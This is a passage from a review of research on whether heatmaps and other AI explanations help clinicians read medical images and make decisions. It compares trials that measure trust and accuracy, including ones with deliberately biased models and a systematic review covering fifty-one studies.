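| Flags kept | Right | Wrong | False-flag rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,160 | 504 | 656 | 0.566 | 1 |
| The 580 with the highest enrichment | 288 | 292 | 0.503 | 1.3 |
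| The 580 with the highest confidence | 336 | 244 | 0.421 | 1.8 |

Even where enrichment worked best, a flag with a well-concentrated map was about as likely to be wrong as right. Selecting flags by confidence lowered the false-flag rate by more than twice as many percentage points as selecting them by enrichment. At the NIH, keeping only the half of flags with the highest enrichment slightly raised the false-flag rate, from 63.6% to 64.8%. The researchers added this comparison after their planned analyses, but its results agree with those analyses.

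Enrichment gives little support here to the possible defence that a heatmap is more useful as an alarm than as reassurance, mainly because few maps would trigger the alarm. Fewer than 3 per cent of the convolutional network's flags had a map with less heat in the chest than an even spread would give, which in Hanoi is at most 34 flags. If all of those flags had been wrong, the alarm would have caught about 5 per cent of the 656 errors. However, a bright spot over a portable marker might still alert a doctor when most of the heat lies inside the chest, and enrichment would not detect that.

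### Confidence and missed findings

Confidence is itself only a modest signal. In Hanoi, 42 per cent of the more confident half of the flags were still wrong. Confidence ranks the flags but doesn't give the doctor a trustworthy probability for any of them, and a network can be confidently wrong about an old scar. Its advantage is consistency, since keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the false-flag rate by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site, for both networks.

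Heatmaps were better at indicating missed findings. When the convolutional network did not flag a finding, the finding was more likely to be present if the map's heat was concentrated in the chest. The network had detected some evidence, but too little to cross the cut-off. A plausible map beside the output "no pneumonia" is therefore a reason for a doctor to look again, rather than reassurance that the network examined the right place. The network's confidence already captures most of this information, because the probability it gives such a finding is also just under the cut-off.

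When the researchers refitted the detector with labelled cases from the new site, enrichment helped somewhat to detect missed findings. The AUC rose by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. Refitting did not improve the detection of wrong flags at any site. A hospital would have to label its own films to get even this benefit, and Chapagai and colleagues think it should use those labels to reset the cut-offs instead. At Stanford, with the NIH's cut-off, the convolutional network detected fewer than 1 per cent of cases of fluid in the lungs, against 42 per cent at the NIH, although it still ranked the films well. A new cut-off could recover many of those cases without relying on anyone to look at a heatmap.

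The study has weaknesses, some of which could make the heatmaps look less informative than they are. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some of the "wrong" flags there were probably right, which would blur any difference between the maps for right and wrong flags. Such labelling errors cannot explain the results at Stanford and in Hanoi, where panels of radiologists supplied the labels. Some findings were also rare, with only ten lung lesions and 16 cases of pneumothorax at Stanford.

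A more serious limit is that enrichment is a crude summary of a heatmap, since it separates the chest from the rest of the film but ignores where in the chest the heat lies. Other measures might do better, such as how much the methods disagree. That disagreement was large. For the convolutional network, LIME's enrichment scores correlated only weakly with those of Grad-CAM and SHAP.

The researchers also did not show the maps to any radiologists. A radiologist might notice that the map highlights a rib instead of the white patch beside it, and rightly discount the flag. But confirmation bias might also lead her to accept a wrong output with more confidence than she would have had without the map.

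## Whether clinicians read their own assumptions into explanations

Critics expect heatmaps to make clinicians more confident than they should be. That prediction combines three claims about how clinicians react:

- They misjudge what the model used.
- Explanations raise their trust regardless of what the explanations contain.
- They more readily believe an explanation that matches an opinion they already hold.

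Each claim could be true without the others. For instance, a radiologist might wrongly assume that the network responded to consolidation and still distrust the software. Many of the experiments tested students or members of the public, who may not react as clinicians do.

### Maps that doctors knew to be unfaithful

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), Han, Ektefaie and colleagues tested 22 doctors from two Massachusetts hospitals and 22 computer science students. The participants classified four chest X-rays as pneumonia or pneumothorax. For each X-ray, they then saw an explanation of a model's output and rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The researchers told them that each X-ray involved a different model and that all the models were 97 per cent accurate.

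Each explanation consisted of a highlighted region, either over the relevant anatomy or somewhere else, and a faithfulness score from 0 to 1. The score was the share of similar inputs for which the explanation's simple stand-in model produced the same or nearly the same output as the black box. Han and colleagues invented the models, drew the regions by hand and made every score very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). The table shows how much each change raised the average rating on the X-rays.

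| Change in the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Region moves to the right place, high score | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Region moves to the right place, low score | +1.11 | 0 |
| Score goes from low to high, region in the right place | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| Score goes from low to high, region in the wrong place | +0.11 | +0.09 |

When the faithfulness score is high, a doctor should care where the highlighted region lies, because a faithful map over the wrong place shows that the model is bad. The 1.81-point difference in ratings at high scores is therefore no sign of bias. A map with a score of 0.05 carries almost no information about the model, so its position should hardly matter, but the doctors still rated the model 1.11 points higher when the map was in the right place. One of them wrote that the heatmaps were "more important than any F value stats", where "F value" means the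 faithfulness score.

The doctors could use the score when they didn't know the subject. In another part of the experiment, the models sorted butterflies by sex. Han and colleagues taught the students, but not the doctors, which wing markings to look for. The doctors then paid little attention to the map's position, while a high score raised their ratings by 0.45 to 0.80 points. The position changed the students' ratings by 1.05 to 1.50 points. Any knowledge of the subject therefore seems to lead people to rely on the map's position, even without medical training.

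Han and colleagues conclude that experts judge a map by whether it agrees with their knowledge, while laypeople judge it by whether it is faithful. The evidence is stronger for experts. Both effects of position on the doctors' X-ray ratings remain significant after correction for the study's 36 tests, whereas the students did not react significantly to either feature of the X-ray explanations. The doctors may also have given the score some weight, since its effect when the region was in the right place only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0026, against a corrected threshold of about 0.0014).

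The experiment comes close to showing that doctors misjudge what a model relies on, but nobody asked them what they thought it had used. To test this directly, researchers could take a network that relies on the portable marker, show doctors an unfaithful heatmap that highlights the lung, and ask which feature they think the network used. Adebayo and colleagues ran a related study with planted faults, but their participants worked with a dog-breed classifier, so the task required no medical judgement.

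### Explanations with nothing in them

The simplest way to test whether an explanation's content matters is to remove that content. A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but gives no information about the output, as when software recommends a scan "because the analysis indicates that a scan is advisable". Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which such explanations produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which reviews research of this kind, reports that the software in that experiment recommended healthy choices.

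Other experiments in the review had less consistent results. In one, placebic explanations raised trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. In another, they made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. In a third, they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. *Beyond Satisfaction* also describes an experiment with chess puzzles, in which people did better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebic ones. So people may trust an empty explanation as much as a good one but learn less from it.

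Explanations do not always raise trust, even outside medicine. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested classifiers that were right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time, each with faithful explanations, random explanations or none. Explanations never raised self-reported trust, and they lowered it for the most accurate classifier. The researchers also measured trust by how often people changed their own answers after seeing the classifier's. On this measure, people trusted the 76 per cent classifier most when its explanations were faithful and mistrusted it most when they were random, so the content of the explanations did matter. People did not trust the 3 per cent classifier, whatever explanation they saw.

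Two more recent experiments did find that explanations raise trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations using rules, pictures or ordinary language all increased people's total score on a trust questionnaire. All three were genuine explanations, so the result shows only that the format made little difference. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated their trust in visual explanations of AI at 3.76 out of 5, and at 4.01 with a written explanation added. Trust rose mainly among people who felt they understood more. That fits the critics' warning about ersatz understanding, but the ratings can't show whether these people did understand more.

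### What clinicians say they trust

In a survey experiment, *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 scenarios involving clinical AI. The scenarios varied three features related to outcomes, including the system's stated accuracy, and five related to process, including its explainability. Explainability had an estimated effect on trust of 0.63, compared with only 0.10 for stated accuracy. A familiar interface (0.71) and agreement within the team (0.64) mattered about as much as explainability.

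The gap between 0.63 and 0.10 depends partly on how far each feature varied. A step from 90 to 92 per cent accuracy, for example, would probably affect trust less than a step from no explanation to a full one. Ríos-Díaz attributes 80.3 per cent of the total effect to the five process features, but these would have accounted for 62.5 per cent if all eight features had mattered equally.

A more serious limit is that the professionals rated descriptions of systems and did not have to decide whether to follow a real one. People's reported trust is a weak guide to whether they would follow it. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which 223 dermatologists classified skin lesions with AI assistance. Their self-reported trust accounted for at most 24 per cent of the variation in how much they relied on the AI.

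Clinicians give a different answer when researchers ask them directly what matters. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez collected 41 questionnaires from health professionals and interviewed six. They ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as reasons for trust or distrust. The professionals may have answered sincerely and still be swayed by an explanation in practice, since people often don't know what influences them. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, 79 per cent of clinicians agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust. Both results reflect what clinicians believe about trust, not an observed effect.

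Studies that showed clinicians actual explanations mostly found that trust increased. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counted 33 assessments of trust or confidence. Trust rose in 24, seven had mixed results, one found no significant effect, and one found that trust fell because the explanations located the disease poorly. Some assessments relied on ratings of how plausible an explanation was, but a radiologist can find a heatmap plausible without trusting the software.

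An increase in trust doesn't show that clinicians ignore the content of explanations, because they may have seen good explanations of good models. In the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations often raised clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, though they occasionally made clinicians accept wrong recommendations. Asan (2025) similarly reports that among 28 health professionals looking for breast cancer, high confidence scores from the software raised trust, to the point of overreliance, and low scores reduced it. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* describes interviews with 16 physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. They generally welcomed the five types of explanation they saw, but stayed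 sceptical of the system.

### Radiologists who rejected the heatmaps

Heatmaps did not reassure the radiologists in a study of distal myopathy, a group of genetic muscle diseases. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) built a network that classified about 95 per cent of MRI scans correctly. Its heatmaps came from a built-in attention mechanism, which gives more weight to some parts of the image than to others. Seven radiologists, mostly residents and clinical researchers with one to nine years of experience, marked the disease on five scans and then assessed the network's maps of the same scans.

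They called the maps "very broad and generic", and none agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it. Their complaints about the maps were fair, because in four of the five maps about two-thirds or more of the heat fell outside the outline a senior radiologist had drawn around the disease.

This is good evidence that not every heatmap reassures clinicians. But the study had no group that saw the network's outputs without heatmaps, so the radiologists might have distrusted the network anyway. Seven people are also too few to show how common the reaction is.

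The clinicians' distrust also doesn't show that they could tell what the network had used. One radiologist wrote, "Not reliable: I disagree with what the AI is highlighting," which is a judgement of plausibility. To test faithfulness, meaning whether the maps showed what mattered to the network, Abbaspour Onari and colleagues blurred each scan bit by bit, once starting with the most highlighted parts and once with the least. If the maps were faithful, the network's output should have changed faster when the most highlighted parts were blurred first. On the muscle scans, the order made almost no difference on average (0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1).

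The maps therefore did badly on faithfulness too, but the radiologists could not have seen that by looking at them. If the same method had happened to highlight the diseased muscle neatly, the radiologists might have been as forgiving as the doctors in Han and colleagues' study were of maps with a score of 0.05.

### When the explanation fits the doctor's view

Both groups of doctors judged maps by comparing them with what they already knew, and clinicians describe doing the same in interviews. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* showed Australian critical-care clinicians different explanations of one prediction. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Seven participants wanted explanations that fitted their own mental model, although four thought a plausible explanation could also challenge their view. HIV clinicians in *Advancing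 Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* likewise based their trust on continual comparison with their own judgement.

A doctor who is usually right has some reason to trust software more when it agrees with her, because software that agrees with her is probably working. This becomes confirmation bias only when she gives the agreement more weight than it deserves. That could easily happen with chest X-rays, since Chapagai and colleagues found that a heatmap concentrated in the chest was almost no evidence that the network was right about a given finding.

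To show that explanations matching a doctor's diagnosis entrench mistakes, researchers would need to study doctors whose initial diagnosis is wrong. Doctors could record a diagnosis for difficult X-rays, and the software could then show a random half of them an explanation that supports their diagnosis and the other half one that doesn't. If the supportive explanations made doctors less likely to correct a wrong diagnosis, that would be harmful confirmation bias. Han and colleagues' results can't settle this, because their analysis of experts included only doctors who had classified all four X-rays correctly.

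*Doctors vs. algorithms* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. In two experiments, physicians worked with an AI system that wrongly classified fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. The physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the system. This looks like confirmation bias, although the mistaken belief came from the system, and the experiments concerned its classifications, not explanations of them.

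An explanation can also influence doctors before they have formed an opinion. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports on an August 2026 study in which people relied on AI more if they saw its explanation before making their own assessment. Confirmation bias doesn't easily explain this, since they had not yet formed a view to confirm. Automation bias is a more likely cause, so critics who say doctors read their own reasoning into heatmaps are probably describing only some of the cases in which explanations mislead.

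The best supported of the three claims is that clinicians favour explanations that match their own views, which is backed by ratings, interviews and complaints from practising clinicians. The more worrying idea that a matching explanation entrenches a wrong diagnosis is still based largely on general psychology. There is less evidence that clinicians misjudge what a model used, which is a reasonable inference from one small experiment with invented models. The weakest claim is that explanations raise trust regardless of their content. The evidence for it comes mainly from studies of placebic explanations in non-clinical tasks, and the radiologists' rejection of the muscle maps is direct evidence against it.

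## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Clinicians' trust in an AI system affects patients only through the decisions clinicians make. A heatmap may raise a doctor's opinion of a system without changing her diagnosis. To learn whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to compare clinicians who see an AI output and its explanation with clinicians who see the output alone. If the comparison group has no AI at all, researchers can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the output.

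Researchers also have to count right and wrong outputs separately. Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong. If an explanation changes clinicians' accuracy by $\Delta_R$ percentage points when the output is right and by $\Delta_W$ points when it is wrong, its overall effect is

$$\Delta = (1-e)\,\Delta_R + e\,\Delta_W$$

An explanation that helps clinicians tell good outputs from bad ones improves their accuracy both when the AI is right ($\Delta_R > 0$) and when it is wrong ($\Delta_W > 0$). An explanation that only persuades them to follow the AI makes $\Delta_R$ positive and $\Delta_W$ negative. Since most outputs of a decent system are right, average accuracy can rise in either case. Suppose a system is wrong for 10 per cent of patients, and an explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by 5 percentage points when the output is right but lowers it by 20 when the output is wrong. Average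 accuracy still rises by 2.5 points, even though clinicians make more mistakes with the patients the system got wrong. An improved average can therefore hide the false reassurance that critics fear, which would show up as a negative $\Delta_W$.

### Studies in which the AI is almost never wrong

Some studies cannot detect false reassurance because they show clinicians no wrong outputs. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024), 121 clinicians diagnosed strep throat, a bacterial infection, from short case descriptions and photographs of the throat. For four cases they had the conventional Modified Centor score, which adds up points for age and symptoms. For four others they had an AI output and the system's accuracy figures, and some also saw a chart of influential features or a set of similar cases.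 The clinicians agreed more with the AI than with the Centor score, and diagnosed more accurately with the AI.

The researchers had so few cases that they made the AI right about every one. With $e=0$, each extra agreement with the AI is an extra correct diagnosis. A chart with random bars would have improved diagnoses as much as a truthful one if clinicians had found it equally persuasive. No group saw the AI output without supporting information, so the gain over the Centor score may not have come from the explanations at all. The experiment is more informative about caution. The clinicians agreed with the AI more often, but they reported trusting it less than the Centor score and asked for more confirmatory tests.

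*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* has a similar weakness. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent. They had already seen every image once when they received the heatmaps. The maps missed or barely highlighted a lesion in only three to five cases, so the radiologists had almost no chance to be misled.

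### A model that diagnosed pneumonia from age

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave clinicians many bad AI outputs. Their trial involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without AI, then six with AI, then one with advice from a hypothetical colleague (The Hospitalist).

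The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see AI outputs alone and 226 to see outputs with heatmaps. In both groups, three of the six AI cases used a standard model and three used models the researchers had deliberately biased. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent. The table shows how each kind of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

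| Source of the output | Output alone | Output with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. To make its heatmaps, the researchers trained a network to predict age and presented it to the clinicians as a pneumonia detector. In the university's example, the heatmap highlights the collarbones, the other chest bones and the spine, where low bone density indicates old age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

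Clinicians who saw the heatmaps did only 2.3 points better with the biased models than those who did not see them, and the difference was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This gives little support to the defenders' claim that an implausible map is a useful warning, even though the heat was plainly in the wrong place.

The trial therefore did not show that heatmaps protected clinicians from the biased models, or that they did any harm. It estimated that heatmaps recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the interval ranged from a slight further loss to a recovery of more than half. The trial is not proof that heatmaps make bad software more dangerous.

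Jabbour attributes the failure to the need for clinicians to understand both the explanation and "what the explanation is communicating". Many participants may not have known what to look for. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7 per cent were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics. Someone who has never heard of shortcuts could easily mistake highlighting over the spine for a quirk of the display. Training might change that, as Cinà and colleagues hope, but the trial did not test clinicians with such training, or radiologists, who routinely decide where on a film the evidence lies.

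The point estimates allow a rough calculation of how much bias would cancel the benefit of AI. If AI help adds $g$ points when the output comes from the standard model and costs $h$ points when it comes from a biased one, gains and losses balance when the share of biased outputs is

$$s = \frac{g}{g+h}$$

Without heatmaps, this is 2.9/(2.9 + 11.3), or about 20 per cent. With heatmaps, it is 4.4/(4.4 + 9.1), or about 33 per cent. This difference doesn't show that heatmaps let a hospital tolerate considerably more bias. Combining the least and most favourable ends of the confidence intervals gives 3 to 42 per cent without heatmaps and 13 to 58 per cent with them. These ranges exaggerate the uncertainty, because the estimates are unlikely to be that far out all at once, but they overlap so much that the gap between 20 and 33 per cent means little. The calculation also assumes that a hospital's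 own faulty outputs would reduce accuracy as much as ones designed to mislead. To use the result, a hospital would need to know its share of biased outputs, and if it knew that, it would presumably have fixed the model.

### Radiologists looking for lung lesions

The best evidence for the defenders of explanations comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked 113 US radiologists whether each of 50 chest radiographs showed a lung lesion. Seven of the radiographs did. All the radiologists saw an AI score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 indicated a possible lesion. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap.

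The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a reader's accuracy on films with lesions and on films without. It was 79.1 per cent with the score alone and 83.8 per cent with the heatmap, a gain of 4.7 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The AI by itself scored 82.2 per cent, better than radiologists with only the score but slightly worse than radiologists with heatmaps.

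A companion experiment used the same design with 48 Siemens factory workers who checked circuit boards for defects. Their balanced accuracy rose from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. But the two groups reacted very differently to wrong outputs.

| Response to the AI | Output alone | Output with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists followed right outputs | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists overruled wrong outputs | 57.7% | 50.8% |
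| Factory workers followed right outputs | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers overruled wrong outputs | 86.4% | 96.9% |

Both changes were positive for the factory workers, so the heatmaps helped them follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. For the radiologists, $\Delta_R$ was +9.7 points and $\Delta_W$ was −6.9, the pattern expected if an explanation makes people more willing to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong. Only the factory workers were more likely to overrule wrong outputs when they had heatmaps, although Senoner and colleagues write in their discussion that experts were. Hatherley and colleagues also overgeneralize when they cite this work as evidence that heatmaps help experts tell right outputs from wrong ones.

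The drop among radiologists may still be due to chance. Judging by its accuracy figures, the AI was wrong on only five of the 50 films, and the researchers report no significance test for the drop. The drop is also small compared with the gain. On average, the heatmaps added four to five correct answers per radiologist on the 45 films where the AI was right, and cost about a third of a correct answer on the five where it was wrong.

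All of the net gain came from healthy patients. Radiologists in both groups found 90.4 per cent of the lesions, while false alarms fell from about 14 to about 10 of the 43 normal films. Fewer false alarms would spare people unnecessary CT scans but would not help a patient whose lesion the radiologist overlooked.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Jabbour and colleagues' trial and the radiologists' experiment differ in almost everything that could matter.

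| | Jabbour and colleagues | Senoner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants | Radiologists |
| Question | How likely is each of three causes of respiratory failure? | Is a lung lesion visible? |
| Evidence | Symptoms, examination, laboratory results, radiograph | Radiograph |
| Heatmap beside bad outputs | From models built to be biased | From an ordinary model that had made a mistake |
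| Share of bad outputs | 3 of 6 cases | 5 of 50 films |

Whether a heatmap helps probably depends most on the diagnostic question. A lung lesion is small and confined to one place, so a heatmap that shows the location nearly answers the question, and the radiologist can look there and decide whether there is a lump. The interpretability gap is wider for respiratory failure. Pneumonia and heart failure can both whiten the same part of a lung, so a clinician who looks where the heatmap points still has to tell them apart.

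The factory workers may have succeeded for a similar reason. Good circuit boards of the same type look alike, and the factory's heatmaps marked deviations from a faultless one, so a worker who looks at the highlighted spot can usually see whether a component is missing. A shadow on a medical image is harder to judge, and two competent radiologists can disagree about it.

The average effect depends on the share of bad outputs, even if readers behave in the same way. With one output in ten wrong, the radiologists' changes raised plain accuracy by about 8 points. (Balanced accuracy rose less because it gives the seven films with lesions as much weight as the 43 without.) If half of the outputs had been wrong, as half were biased in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, the same behavior would have added only 1.4 points.

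Senoner and colleagues suggest another reason. They mention an earlier study in which explanations added only 1.5 points, which matches the gain with Jabbour and colleagues' standard model, and propose that biased explanations had reduced the participants' trust in the AI. That is possible, but clinicians who had lost trust in the AI should have stopped following the biased models. Instead, they followed them and lost 9 points of accuracy.

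### Heatmaps that added little to the output

In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) had 35 neurosurgeons each grade gliomas, a kind of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. The AI's explanations were heatmaps made with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the image. To try to rule out unfaithful explanations, the researchers chose SmoothGrad from 16 methods for being truthful to the model's decision process.

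The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that the neurosurgeons were right 82.5 per cent of the time working alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI output, and 88.5 per cent with the heatmap as well. The gain from the AI output was statistically significant, but the further 0.8 percentage points with the heatmap were not. The model's accuracy was 88.0 per cent, which suggests that the neurosurgeons could have done about as well by copying it.

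When the heatmap led a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31 per cent of the time. A net gain of 0.8 points means the heatmaps changed only about 2 per cent of grades, assuming every change turned a wrong grade into a right one or the reverse. So the heatmaps seem to have done little harm mainly because the neurosurgeons seldom acted on them.

The review describes several other experiments in which heatmaps did not improve on the AI output. Colour-coded maps did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists. Among 28 clinicians looking for breast cancer, accuracy was highest with the simplest AI display and fell as the researchers added maps of the tumour's position and further detail. The clinicians also said that more detail made the system harder to understand.

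Two experiments outside the review's main tally tested how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice. In one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced their reliance on incorrect AI suggestions. This failure is more telling in one respect because the researchers drew the explanations by hand and could avoid the coarse, misplaced patches that real methods produce. The other experiment tracked physicians' eyes and found that they looked at the explanation no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. A warning that depends on clinicians studying the map closely when the advice is wrong will not work if they look at it the same way every time.

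### Boxes on the film and examples beside it

Researchers led from Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation other than heatmaps among 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest practised internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters of the physicians were residents. Each read eight chest radiographs with advice from a simulated AI, which was right about six and wrong about two.

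Some of the physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the film that the advice was supposedly based on. The others saw a global explanation, the patient's film next to a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, with a statement that the AI had found the two similar. The table shows how often the physicians made the correct diagnosis.

| AI advice | Box on the film | Typical example |
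|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The box was clearly better than the examples when the advice was right. Accuracy fell sharply with both when the advice was wrong, and the small difference in favour of examples was not significant. The researchers caution that they may have had too few wrong cases to detect a real difference. Every group received an explanation with the advice, so the experiment cannot show whether either type was better than advice alone.

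The results suggest that the boxes encouraged physicians to rely on the AI's advice without verifying it, which the researchers call "simple trust". Physicians with boxes spent less time on the advice and agreed with it sooner, whether or not it was correct. Because the AI was right three times out of four, agreeing quickly usually led to the right answer. In a hospital where the software performed worse, the same habit could do more harm than good. The physicians' ratings did not reveal this pattern, because they rated the two types of explanation about equally useful.

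When the AI's advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes only when its stated confidence was low, and the other physicians only when it was high. Radiologists may have needed a box for a subtle pneumonia but not for an obvious one, while the other physicians may have needed a high confidence figure before they relied on the box. Both patterns come from only eight films, so a hospital would be unwise to design its software around them.

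Radiologists interviewed for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of software that classifies how far a cancer has spread, also found that different explanations exposed different mistakes. An explanation tied to individual lesions let them check each lesion, but it was too shallow to show why the system had assigned a particular stage. A more abstract type could reveal errors in the overall decision, but the radiologists found it hard to interpret. These impressions from interviews don't show how many errors anyone would have caught at work.

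### Explanations corrected to suit doctors

Explanations might help clinicians more if they agreed with medical knowledge. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, built a system that recommends insulin doses and lists the factors behind each one. It produces these lists with a method related to SHAP that also scores pairs of factors, so it can show effects that arise only when two factors combine. Three specialists reviewed the lists, and the researchers turned their objections into rules that the explanations had to satisfy.

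One patient's insulin before lunch had gone down from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch had gone up. In the original explanation, this combination counted as a reason for a lower dose, which made no medical sense. With the rules in place, it counted as a reason for a higher dose. The share of the specialists' chosen factors that appeared in the system's top ten rose from 58.6 to 80.6 per cent.

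But the rules changed only the explanation and left the model that calculated the dose as it was. If the model had treated the rise in blood sugar as a reason to give less insulin, the original explanation was faithful and had exposed a fault. The corrected explanation would hide that fault by giving sound medical reasoning that the model had not used. Agreement with specialists measures how plausible an explanation is, and pursuing it in this way could produce the false reassurance that critics warn about.

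He and colleagues then asked eight clinicians to choose doses for 40 cases, with at least a week between rounds.

| Help given | Average error, in units of insulin | Confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The average error is how far the clinicians' doses were from the dose that a panel of specialists recommended. Clinicians did significantly better with both the suggested dose and the explanation than with no help. Adding the explanation to the dose reduced the error from 1.01 to 0.89, but this change was not significant. Part of it might come from practice, because the clinicians saw the same cases in every round and always saw the explanations last. Their confidence still rose at each step. Accuracy improved mainly among the four clinicians with one to three years' experience and hardly changed among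 their seniors.

In ten cases, the researchers replaced the explanations with faulty ones, made by shuffling the factors and their effects, without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior clinicians were affected most. So the content of an explanation can matter to clinicians, which counts against the idea that any explanation would reassure them equally. The clinicians who benefit most from good explanations may also be the most vulnerable to faulty ones.

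The experiment provides less clear evidence about harm to patients. The researchers measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so the score can fall when a clinician sensibly becomes less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation. They also paired the faulty explanations with the AI's usual doses, whereas false reassurance typically involves a convincing explanation of a wrong output.

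### Weighing fifty-one studies

The systematic review of imaging research, published in May 2026, covered 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Of these, 37 included heatmaps or other attribution methods, which score the parts of an image by their influence on the model's output. The table shows how many studies explicitly measured each outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
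|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Perceived usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two-thirds share of studies in which explanations improved decisions on these counts is too generous, because the review accepted comparisons with clinicians who had no AI. It lists the neurosurgeons among the positive results because their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent, although nearly all of that rise came from the AI output. The table does not show how many of the other 22 positive studies would still be positive if the comparison were with clinicians who saw only the output.

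Most of the studies were also small, with ten clinicians or fewer in 33 of the 51. Only eight had a low risk of bias. The largest study tested 118 people without medical expertise. The review cites neither Jabbour and colleagues' trial nor Senoner and colleagues' experiment, which were larger than almost every study it included.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, the scoping review that also examined trust, gives a narrower count. Of its 13 studies on explanations and performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse with explanations than with unexplained AI. Counting studies ignores their size and quality, but these mixed results fit the individual experiments better than the two-thirds success rate does.

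The imaging review mainly concludes that attribution maps improve clinicians' perceptions more clearly than their decisions. The difference is small across all its studies, of which 76 per cent found better understanding and 68 per cent found better decisions. The evidence for the conclusion comes from the more rigorous studies. In one survey, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps as understandable and trustworthy, and 31 geneticists were similarly pleased with heatmaps of patients' faces. Among the rigorous studies that measured decisions, the maps did not significantly help the neurosurgeons, and the breast cancer clinicians did worse with more detail. In an emergency department, 45 physicians who received AI outputs with Grad-CAM maps during the covid-19 pandemic did not change their diagnoses.

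Clinicians' own reports of whether explanations help are a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. The review cites a test in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an AI's output. If a hospital asked its doctors whether the heatmaps helped, they would probably say yes, regardless of the effect on patients.

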